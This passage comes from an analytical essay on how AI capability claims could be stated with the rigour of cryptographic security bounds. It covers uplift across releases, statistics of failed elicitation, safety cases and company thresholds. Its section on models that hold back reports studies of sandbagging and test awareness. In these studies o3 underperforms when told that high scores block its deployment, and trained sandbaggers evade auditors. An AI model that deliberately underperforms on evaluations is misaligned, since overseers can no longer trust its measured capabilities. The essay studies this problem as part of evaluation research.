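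Neighbouring rows differ in only one string. To test whether a single string is random, someone can put it in the fourth position, surround it with three generated strings and one random one, and run the distinguisher. This gives an advantage of 4 points on the single string. Someone who doesn't know which position is best can pick one at random and get 2 points on average. *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* proves the general result that if nobody can recognize one generated string with an advantage above ε, then nobody can recognize five with an advantage above 5ε, apart from a small allowance for the computation needed to produce the extra strings.

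In cryptography, this addition is usually harmless. For example, five steps of 2^-48 total less than 2^-45. But uplift comes in whole percentage points, so a few steps can add up to a large change.

### Five releases that each pass

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task without any model. A company releases five models in turn, and its rule allows each to raise that share by at most 5 percentage points over the previous model.

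| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | | |
| 1 | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |

Every release passes, but together they add 15 points, three times the limit. If each release were compared with having no model, the second would have failed. The rule would have allowed a total of up to 25 points. To keep the total within 5 points over five releases, the company would have to limit each release to 1 point. If the limit is a ratio, the increases multiply, so a limit of 1.5 per release allows a 7.6-fold increase over five releases.

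Small steps are also hard to detect. At the 90% power that Hong and colleagues aimed for, a trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 13%, but only about 110 to detect a rise from 10% to 25%. A company that ran a trial of ordinary size for each release could report "no significant difference" five times in a row while the rate rose from 10% to 25%.

The gains add up only if each model's success rate is the same when it is the new model in one study and the old one in the next. The rate may rise between studies because users get better at prompting or somebody publishes a good scaffold. If release 1 rises from 13% to 15% this way, the baseline in the next study is 15%, and neither comparison includes the extra 2 points.

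### The previous model or no model

Researchers disagree about what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next, while others use it for what people gain from having AI at all. Many capability thresholds also don't specify whether the people in the baseline have AI assistance.

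A company can make a good case for using existing models as the baseline, because its decision affects only what the new release adds. If criminals already gain 12 points from a rival's model that anyone can download, withholding a similar model protects almost nobody. If the limit were 5 points over having no model, the company couldn't release even a weaker model that adds no danger. A control group without AI is also increasingly artificial, since real attackers have no reason to avoid chatbots.

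But the number of people able to cause harm depends on the total, which a government preparing for attacks needs to know. Measuring against the previous model also treats that model as fixed, although its developer may be able to withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards. And if several companies all use the best public model as their baseline, they can take turns adding 3 points without any of them exceeding the limit.

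The right baseline depends partly on what the decision-maker can still change. A single company can't withdraw its rivals' models, so it has reason to include them when it asks what its own release would add. A government may be able to restrict every model except those people have already downloaded, in which case only the downloaded models belong in its baseline. Each new publication of weights raises the baseline for the next one, so a limit on total uplift has to use the baseline from a fixed date.

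Repeating a large trial against a fixed baseline for every release would be slow and expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with the relationship estimated from earlier trials, and running new trials mainly as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. The novice trial is a reason for caution, because its models had done very well on biology benchmarks but produced no clear uplift in the main result. Such predictions could help a developer decide which models to test first, but the developer would still need occasional trials against the fixed baseline to measure how much the releases have added in total.

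## What can support the claim that a model cannot do something

A company that promises to keep a model's uplift below some limit is making a "cannot" claim, because the promise covers every user within a given budget. A single successful elicitor refutes the claim, but testers can try only a few, and failures are evidence only about the elicitors that failed.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of hacking tools, asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. Results can differ greatly between elicitors. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on certain tasks for AI agents, changing the elicitation mattered much more than changing the model version.

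The number of successes needed to support a "can" claim depends on the success rate claimed. One success in ten runs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 0.5%. To support a claim of at least 30% with the same confidence, the elicitor would have to succeed in at least six of the ten runs.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose an elicitor fails in all of n independent runs. If its true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

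p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Under a limit of 1% per run, an attacker can still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs on the same task. To show that the chance over all 100 runs is below 1%, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a success. Cryptographers don't get bounds as small as the 2^-48 for AES-128 from testing. Matching that bound with tests would take about 840 trillion runs, which would cost over $8 trillion at one cent each.

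The runs also have to be independent. If 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model always gets the same result on a given task, they count as only 30 independent runs. The bound for a new task is then 9.5%.

How much a clean test result should change someone's mind depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research group, compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful answers, with one rate half the other. The test has 520 prompts and finds no harmful answers. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which makes it good evidence for that rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Tests of feasible size therefore provide the least evidence about rare harms, which include many of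 the worst ones.

Kaur also shows that using a better elicitor can provide more evidence than running thousands of extra prompts. Suppose a team of experts would have a 90% chance of getting M to do X if M were capable of it. One failed attempt by the team then cuts the odds that M is capable by a factor of ten. But someone has to justify the 90% figure. Evaluators could try the team's methods on other models that definitely have the capability, though M might respond differently.

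These calculations don't cover any elicitor that the testers didn't try. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games would have had the same effect no matter how many times ARC Prize had repeated its original runs.

### A reduction in outline

Cryptographers use reductions to make claims about attackers they have never seen. A simple example involves the pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a short seed into a long string.

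The sender and receiver share a secret seed s. To encrypt a message, the sender computes G(s) and uses it as the pad, as in counter mode. The receiver computes the same pad to recover the message. They use each seed for only one message.

Suppose an adversary A wins the left-or-right game against this scheme with advantage ε, which means that it guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε/2. Then anyone can use A to build a distinguisher D that tells generated strings from random ones:

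1. D presses its button once and receives a string Y.
2. D tosses a coin to pick the left or the right message of A's pair, and encrypts it with Y as the pad.
3. D hands the ciphertext to A. It outputs 1 if A guesses the coin correctly, and 0 otherwise.

If Y came from the generator, A is attacking the real scheme, so D outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + ε/2. If Y is truly random, A is attacking a one-time pad, whose ciphertext contains no information about the coin, so D outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. D's advantage is the difference, ε/2.

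A's advantage is therefore at most twice that of the best distinguisher with nearly the same running time. If no distinguisher within the budget has an advantage above 2^-41, no adversary has one above 2^-40. D only has to run A, however A works, so the argument also covers attacks that nobody has invented. A claim that a model cannot do something must likewise cover methods that nobody has invented.

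### Assumptions that somebody could refute

The proof is conditional, since the generator might be weak. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, points out that proving a scheme secure under an assumption shows only that either the scheme is secure or the assumption is false. Such a proof adds little confidence if the assumption is as doubtful as the scheme. In Naor's example, a cryptographer called Alice bases the security of a new signature scheme on an assumption about two new components. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this assumption is any weaker than "this signature scheme is secure".

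Naor proposes sorting assumptions by how easily someone could show they are false. Ideally, the designer publishes a puzzle that people can solve if the assumption is false, and outsiders can check the solution. In the table, ε is the success probability that the assumption rules out.

| Category | How a refutation works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | A short puzzle with a quick check | Factoring large numbers is hard |
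| Falsifiable | The same, but the puzzle and the check may grow with 1/ε | Breaking RSA is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | The checker may have to run the attacker's program | AES is a secure block cipher |
| None of these | Even with the program in hand, it may be unclear whether the attacker has won | Any program that produces a certain pair of numbers must "know" a third |

AES is in the third category because its adversary chooses each query based on earlier answers, which no fixed puzzle can reproduce. Naor adds that AES doesn't seem to rest on any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". Engineers use it anyway because it is several orders of magnitude faster than ciphers proven secure on the assumption that a problem such as factoring is hard.

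Trust in AES rests on a public conjecture and a history of failed attacks. NIST published the standard in 2001, and nobody has since published a practical attack on the full cipher. Naor considers such a history a major reason to adopt an assumption, although he leaves it out of his categories. Such a history is not a guarantee, since SIKE also survived years of public study before somebody broke it on a laptop.

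### How much of this a capability claim can use

A "cannot" claim that follows the template can reach the same category as AES. It states that every elicitor within O and B succeeds with probability below ε, and anyone who doubts this can submit an elicitor for a referee to run on fresh tasks. The number of runs needed grows with 1/ε. Publishing a list of unsolved tasks wouldn't be enough, because somebody might solve them without M. If the claim leaves out O, B or W, it falls into the last category, because two people can watch the same run and disagree about whether it refutes the claim.

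Reductions between tasks are possible too. Suppose an elicitor gets M to produce an input that crashes a program. Running the program on that input reveals the function in which it crashes. So if no elicitor can get M to name that function within a certain budget, no elicitor can get M to produce a crashing input within a slightly smaller budget. This argument applies to every elicitor, just as the one about the generator applies to every adversary.

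But the argument only replaces one claim about M with another, which testers then have to support with more failed attempts. In cryptography, a chain of such arguments ends at a problem that nobody has been able to solve. Some claims about models also rest on such a problem. For example, if factoring is as hard as people believe, no elicitor can get M to factor a 3072-bit RSA number on a laptop. But this is equally true of every other model and every human, so it isn't evidence of a limitation specific to M.

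Some experts can already do most of the tasks that worry regulators, so those tasks can't be hard in the way factoring is. If M fails at them, it probably didn't acquire the necessary knowledge or skill in training. Nobody knows how to establish from the weights that M lacks this knowledge or skill, or how to prove that no prompt could supply it. For now, AI evaluators can therefore offer a public conjecture, like the one that AES is secure, but not a reduction to a hard problem.

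### Theorems about learning

Some theorems about machine learning rest on cryptographic assumptions. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study how to defend a model against inputs designed to make it fail. In their three-round game, a trainer produces a model, an attacker who has seen the model submits an input, and a defender responds.

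- In defence by **detection**, the defender has to flag the input as suspicious unless the model answers it correctly.
- In defence by **mitigation**, the defender may also compute a better answer, using fresh examples that the model never saw in training.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for classification, where each input has one correct answer, a task allows detection exactly when it allows mitigation. For generative settings, where many answers can be correct, they construct a task that allows mitigation but not detection. Their proof for this task assumes that three advanced cryptographic tools exist, including a form of encryption that lets people compute on data without decrypting it.

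Each input in the constructed task has a difficulty level. A correct answer to an input at level k is another input, at level k + √k (rounded down) or higher. A model needs at least k training examples to answer inputs at level k. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until one is too difficult for it, which takes at most a few hundred rounds for a model trained on 10,000 examples. A defender can still answer that input after drawing more examples, roughly the square root of the original number.

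This construction comes very close to a proof that a model cannot do something. A model trained on too few examples can't answer the harder inputs, no matter who prompts it. Gluch and Goldwasser could prove this because they designed the task and used digital signatures to control what each example makes possible. Software flaws and virology have no such design, and nobody knows how many examples a model needs to learn them. The budgets in the theorem are also numbers of training examples that grow without limit, whereas a regulator wants to know about one finished model and an attacker with, say, $10,000.

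### The cyber inability safety case

Without a proof, a developer can still write down the whole argument so that others can attack each step. Engineers in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation call this a safety case. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drafted one for the claim that a hypothetical AI system is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. It breaks the claim down step by step until test results can support it:

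| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The claims below |
| Types of attack | Neither conventional nor novel attacks create such a risk | The claims below for conventional attacks, monitoring after release for novel ones |
| Risk models | The system can't raise a technical non-expert to a higher level in, for example, finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Earlier research and experts for the choice of scenarios, the claims below for each scenario |
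| Proxy tasks | The system stays below a set score on two suites of hacking puzzles | Expert judgment and experiments for the choice of puzzles and scores |
| Evaluation | The measured scores are low, and better elicitation would not have raised them much | Test results, independent review, further training, audits |

The template describes its attackers much as B does. The technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The next level up is a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience.

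The step from risk models to proxy tasks resembles a reduction in cryptography. It assumes that a system able to help with a real attack would also do well on the proxy tasks. A cryptographer would have to give a procedure for turning success at the first into success at the second. Goemans and colleagues instead rely on experts and on experiments with people. A model might score badly on the proxy tasks and still help a non-expert a great deal, for instance by explaining error messages.

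They acknowledge such gaps, leaving three claims as assumptions "unsupported by evidence". One of these, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. It is less obvious that the case has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, or that a score could be too low for only two main reasons, careless elicitation and a model that deliberately underperforms.

The claim about elicitation is probably the weakest part of the case, because it has to cover every elicitor. For the most demanding scenarios, evaluators following the template keep improving prompts, scaffolds and training until the gains diminish and no known method is expected to bring a large improvement. "Known" here means known to the evaluators, and Goemans and colleagues note that other people may keep their improvements secret and that a state may have private data on software flaws. They suggest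 setting the thresholds low enough to leave a margin, but don't say how large it should be.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in the argument. They took a fragment with only seven components, all of which must hold. Having 95% confidence in the fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the fragment would be only 48%. They doubt that developers can reach 99.3% for judgments about uncertain future events. They suggest that confidence might be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim, but they leave this as an open question.

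Models have since improved so much that the developer of a leading one could hardly complete this safety case. Hacking puzzles were a sensible place to look for a model's limits in 2024, but by the end of 2026 AISI had seen models take over entire simulated networks. The developer of a leading model would instead need what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, conceding that the model is capable and relying on safeguards. That argument also includes a "cannot" claim, that nobody with the permitted access can get past the safeguards. The inability case can still work for weaker models and for harder tasks.

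### Prizes for a successful elicitor

A company could build a record of failed attempts by offering a prize. It would publish the claim with its O, B, W and ε, and pay anyone whose elicitor has a success rate above ε in the referee's runs. Naor also wants the solver's chance of winning to be close to 1 if the assumption is false, so that people have a reason to try. The referee would therefore have to run each entry enough times to detect a success rate only slightly above ε.

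An unclaimed prize is evidence only about searches that the prize makes worthwhile. If a search costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of success, an entrant motivated only by money needs a prize of at least $500,000. An unclaimed prize of $20,000 would be little evidence about what a criminal syndicate could elicit with a million dollars. Someone who finds a good elicitor might also earn more by selling it to the syndicate than by claiming the prize.

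AES has stayed the same since 2001, so every failed attack adds to the same record. A company may replace its model after a few months, and the record for the new version starts from zero. Models with published weights are better suited to building such a record, because the files don't change and anyone can study them for years. But if somebody then shows that the model can do the task, the company can't withdraw it.

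For dangerous tasks, the company would have to use harmless stand-ins, since it can't invite the public to design a pathogen. It would then have to argue that failure on the stand-in implies failure on the real task, as in the safety case.

### Bigger budgets and more help

Testers can also run the model at increasing budgets and extrapolate, but this doesn't work if they record only complete successes. If AISI had stopped at 10 million tokens on its simulated company network, it would have seen only failures, and extrapolating from them would have predicted failure at larger budgets too. Yet Claude Mythos Preview sometimes succeeded with 100 million. The number of completed steps gives an earlier warning because it rises before the first full success.

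Even a good curve describes only one way of eliciting the model. It predicts how the same scaffold would perform with more tokens, but a new scaffold's curve may start higher or rise faster. Extrapolation therefore helps estimate what an attacker could do with the tester's scaffold and a larger budget, but not what an attacker could do with a better scaffold.

Giving the model extra help covers some of those ideas. Cryptanalysts learn about a cipher's security margin by attacking weakened versions of it, and *CryptanalysisBench* includes such versions for the same reason. A tester can similarly add hints until the model succeeds. In some of the tests Goemans and colleagues describe, a human supervisor varies the amount of help to find the minimum the model needs.

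A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence that it can't do the task if it was given help. An elicitor can always ignore a hint, so if no elicitor succeeds with the hint, none succeeds without it. If a model can't exploit a flaw even when an expert tells it where the flaw is and which technique to use, an attacker would have to find the flaw and also give the model better advice than the expert did. But if the model succeeds once it is told the location, anyone who can find the location some other way can use the model to exploit the flaw, so the safety margin is small. The tester still has to guess which kinds of help an attacker might provide.

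### Models that hold back

One might object that the comparison with ciphers fails here, because a language model may detect that it is being tested and perform worse as a result. AES applies the same fixed, published rule to a cryptanalyst's query as to any other input.

The definition of Cap holds despite this objection. M's weights are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output probabilities. If M does badly whenever a prompt looks like a test, an elicitor whose prompts look like ordinary work will do better, and Cap takes the best elicitor.

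However, the evidence for a "cannot" claim is weaker if all 300 failed runs looked like tests, because the failures may share a cause that is absent when a real attacker uses the model. The calculated limit of 1% still holds for elicitors that look like tests, but people worry about the ones that don't.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which examines how a model behaves rather than what it can do. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that the rate in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one part of the training of OpenAI's o3, even though that part included no alignment training. The rate in capability tests stayed at zero.

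That zero is mildly reassuring for capability claims, but the measure counts only what the model writes down. A broader measure, which includes any reasoning about graders or monitoring, rose in both kinds of test.

Another experiment tested directly for underperformance by having the model answer questions after being told that a high score would block its deployment. The released version of o3 showed the unwanted behaviour in 10.8% of cases, up from 1.7% at the end of that stretch of training.

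A model that deliberately fails in 10.8% of runs is unlikely to cause a false "cannot" claim. If it could otherwise do a task half the time, it would still succeed in about 45% of runs. Even if it held back in 90% of runs, it would succeed in 5%, or about 15 times in 300. Only a model that held back almost every time would be likely to fail all 300.

Evaluators might not notice a model that deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of testers couldn't reliably pick out models trained to underperform, although further training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the models' full performance. In theory, a model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient test of its answers would reveal. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) concludes that a safety case based only on a model's behaviour has to assume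 that the model cooperates with the tests.

A developer can state this assumption in the claim, as cryptographers do with theirs, by writing that either no elicitor within O and B succeeds with probability ε, or M held back during the tests. Others can then test whether M held back, for example by giving it the same tasks once as an obvious test and once as part of ordinary-looking work. If M does clearly better on the disguised tasks, its failures in the obvious tests are no longer evidence that it lacks the ability. If it does equally badly on both, it may lack the ability, or it may have recognized the disguised tasks as tests too.

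## How present reports, company frameworks and rules state their claims

Several large AI companies have published policies that set capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company has to add safeguards or stop development. Saying whether a new model has crossed a threshold is therefore a capability claim with practical consequences, and comparing the claim with the template can show how much it leaves unspecified.

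### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with tools is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.) A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

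The threshold describes the elicitor fairly well, as someone who sets a goal and then leaves the model alone. It sets no limit on time, money or attempts, and it gives no success rate. The winning condition is also vague, because readers may disagree about how many systems are "many" and which ones are "hardened".

OpenAI applied the threshold to Astra in two steps. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. In the template's terms, nobody had yet shown that Cap was high enough, but OpenAI no longer had grounds to say that it was too low. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

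On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had met the threshold. It also restated the threshold more plainly, saying that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording is easier to satisfy than the original, because a person who corrects the model once an hour is intervening but not guiding each step.

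The main evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave Astra source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, and barred the supervising experts from contributing ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some security features that the public version had, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

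These tests specify the elicitor and the access much more precisely than the threshold does. The budget is less clear, because 64 subagents over 41 hours could mean anything up to 2,624 agent-hours, and OpenAI gives no cost. OpenAI also doesn't say how many runs or targets failed. One success in one run would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 5%.

Irregular also tested Astra, without internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, some through previously unknown flaws, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, since the tests differed in access and probably in budget, and the two teams may define "hardened" differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, finds little agreement among companies on best practice in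 security.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI comes closer to the template. In one test, automated attackers adapt their jailbreaks to Astra's answers, and OpenAI reports how often Astra withstands all n attempts for different values of n, which gives a success rate as a function of the budget. In its biology tests, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that safety training can't hide a capability. On one set of 60 questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold.

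### A dispute over three words

Loose wording has already caused a dispute about compliance. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed that OpenAI then failed to add the safeguards its framework required against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if the cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated.

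The framework includes those three words in its description of the risk but doesn't repeat the condition in its list of required safeguards, so each side can cite part of the text. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. It doesn't specify how long the series must be or how often the model must complete it. If OpenAI had written "eight hours of unsupervised work with a 50% success rate", the critics could have asked for the test result.

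Restating a threshold can also change it. In the framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it automates certain attacks or removes other bottlenecks to scaling them up. OpenAI later wrote in a post that High includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions. A model that gives excellent advice but can't complete an attack might meet the second description but not the first.

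OpenAI may soon replace this wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still used the existing threshold to classify Astra in September.

### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model meets CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree is an example of a basic background.

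According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to concern help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new wording concerns whether the model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saves a good team half its time without replacing anyone's expertise could meet the old threshold and not the new one.

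Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, so a claim that a model doesn't cross CB-2 should include the policy version and the date. In April, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research because readers had pointed out unclear language. Cryptographers also repair definitions after colleagues find faults in them, so frequent revision isn't necessarily a bad sign.

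In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It had reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5 in June, but called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic considered the uplift from the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 "limited" for people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

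The cyber thresholds of Frontier Model Forum members use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which leave each developer to decide what counts. The Forum acknowledges the problem. Readers can't tell whether a "significant" uplift means 2 percentage points or 20.

The table compares the wording of five claims with the template. "Implied" means a word in the claim suggests the field without specifying it.

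| Claim | Actor | Access | Budget | Success rate | Baseline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Stated: no human intervenes | Implied: "tool-augmented" | Missing | Missing | Missing | Stated: September 2026 |
| Astra is treated as High in biology and chemistry | Stated: a novice with a basic technical background | Missing | Missing | Missing | Stated: tools available in 2021 | Stated: September 2026 |
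| Opus 5 is treated as CB-1 | Stated: people with a basic technical background | Missing | Missing | Missing | Implied: "help" | Stated: July 2026 |
| Opus 5 is not CB-2 | Implied: weapon developers who need specialists | Missing | Missing | Missing | Implied: world-leading specialists | Stated: July 2026 |
| Mythos 5 uplifts well-resourced actors | Stated, but only as "well-resourced" | Stated: without safeguards | Implied: "well-resourced" | Missing | Implied: "uplift" | Stated: June 2026 |

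None of the five gives a success rate or an expiry date. The strongest entry is the baseline for High in biology, where OpenAI compares the novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because that year is fixed, a series of releases can't each pass by being only slightly better than the last. The baseline is hard to test, however, because researchers would have to recreate the internet of 2021 for the control group.

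The documents behind these claims often contain budgets that the claims omit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 at first gave a limit of one million tokens for one test, and Anthropic corrected this a week later to "an unlimited token budget".

### What the EU and NIST ask testers to do

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires testers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers realistically could, and to match the scaffolds and tools that people are expected to use with the model. The Code thus ties the budget to an attacker, much as NIST ties its categories of post-quantum encryption to AES. But the developer decides who the relevant attackers are and what resources they have,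 whereas the AES benchmark is the same for every cipher designer.

NIST's guidance on misuse risk, whose second public draft appeared in January 2025, is also voluntary. It asks developers to describe who might misuse a model, with what resources and for what task, and then to assess the risk from those people. A developer who did this with numbers would specify the actor and much of the budget. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable success rate.

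A company can take official guidance into account and still use unquantified words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a risk assessment that draws, where appropriate, on legal and policy guidance and feedback from outside bodies, but its definition of cyberattack risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

### How TLS 1.3 turns a bound into a rule

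TLS 1.3, a protocol that protects web traffic, divides data into records of up to 2^14 bytes (16 kilobytes). It often encrypts them with AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with a tag that exposes forgeries. The 2018 standard for TLS 1.3, RFC 8446, gives a limit of about 2^24.5 (24 million) full-size records on one connection to keep an adversary's advantage near 2^-57. Software should switch to a new key before reaching that limit.

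The earlier bound for counter mode shows where such a limit comes from:

1. An AES block has 2^4 bytes, so a full record contains 2^10 blocks.
2. The permitted 2^24.5 records contain 2^34.5 blocks.
3. With σ = 2^34.5, the bound 0.5σ^2/2^128 equals 2^-60.

The standard's figure is eight times higher, but it covers authenticated encryption as a whole, where an adversary can also win by forging a record.

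To derive the rule, one chooses an acceptable advantage and calculates how much data it allows. The bound grows with the square of the data, so allowing ten times as many records would raise it a hundredfold. The limit is about 390 gigabytes, which a server sending one gigabit per second would reach in 52 minutes. The software only has to count records, and its operator does not need to know anything about the attacker.

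Mathematics doesn't determine the acceptable advantage, which people had to choose. The calculation also assumes that AES itself has no weakness.

### Which AI rules could be derived this way

**Query limits** would need an upper bound on the probability that any single attempt gets past the safeguards. If that probability is never above p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is at most np. For p = 1 in 100,000 and an acceptable total of 1%, the limit would be 1,000 attempts. Testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to support such a small p, and the result would cover only the attacks they tried. The company also has to know how many accounts one attacker can open, because 100 accounts with 1,000 attempts each could bring the chance of success to 63%.

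A company could use OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers as a shortcut, setting the limit at the largest n for which the model withstands all n attempts in at least 99% of cases. That limit would depend on how good the test attackers are, and real ones may be better. The limit might also be stricter than necessary, since OpenAI ran the test without the filters that protect the finished product.

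Setting **retesting dates** would require knowing the attackers' budget, the largest budget at which the last test found no success, and the rate at which prices fall. If prices fall by a factor of r each year, the earlier formula for ageing prices implies that a claim meant to hold for t years needs a test with r^t times the attackers' budget. The EU Code asks companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. With r between 5 and 10, a claim meant to hold for six months needs a test with 2.2 to 3.2 times the attackers' budget. Better scaffolds would require an additional margin, which nobody knows how to calculate.

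**Access tiers** would need the success rate at each access level, the number of people admitted, and the share of them who would misuse the model. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity features first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders, but published no calculation of how large these groups should be. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Tier | People | Share who misuse it | Success rate of each misuser | Expected successes |
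|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded product | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| Full access for vetted testers | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.15 |

If the company accepted 0.1 expected successes per tier, it could admit only about 330 testers. But its figure for the share of misusers among vetted people would be little more than a guess, and the expected number of successes is proportional to that share.

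In each case, the company needs an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve. The designers of TLS could base theirs on a theorem and a long-tested conjecture about AES, whereas an AI company has a limited number of failed attacks as evidence. The company should therefore state in its rules what happens when someone refutes the bound, for example that the query limit drops until it has tested the model again.

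### One sentence, rewritten

Anthropic's sentence about Mythos 5 and "well-resourced threat actors" would look like this as a bounded claim:

> As of June 2026, a team of ____ people with ____ training, who can use Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards through ____ and spend at most $____ over ____ months, completes ____ with probability at least ____. The same team without Mythos 5, but with ____, completes it with probability ____.

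The original specifies only the model, the absence of safeguards and the date, which leaves nine blanks. The word "well-resourced" narrows some of them slightly, but in RAND's attacker classes it could describe a criminal syndicate or a leading state agency with a thousand times as much money. A government would prepare for the two very differently.

Anthropic may be able to fill in several blanks from its own tests. It can't measure the two probabilities directly, because nobody is allowed to run a trial in which teams build real weapons. For those, it would have to name a harmless stand-in for the task, or give a range and say it comes from expert judgment. Even a blank is useful, because readers can see from it which evidence to ask for.

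### Objections to bounded reporting

A developer who has to state a budget may pick one low enough for the model to pass. This is a danger because the same model looks much weaker on AISI's hacking tasks with a small token budget than with a large one. But developers can already pick a low budget without telling anyone, and publishing it at least lets critics object. Developers can also make a model look safer by assuming a weak attacker. The Frontier Model Forum notes that company frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers and rarely cover highly skilled groups with ample resources, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. A regulator could prevent both practices by prescribing a few attacker classes and requiring a result for each.

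Publishing the cost of a successful attack may also help criminals, by showing them that it is worth trying. OpenAI withheld technical details and the names of the products that Astra broke into, because some systems might not have been repaired yet. A company can similarly publish a cost band, such as "between $1,000 and $10,000", and give the exact figures and prompts only to reviewers. Anthropic's policy already provides for redactions and external review. The band would still reveal something to criminals, but they can learn an attack's cost by trying it, while most potential victims can't. When a cheap attack works on systems that nobody has repaired, there is a good case for delaying publication.

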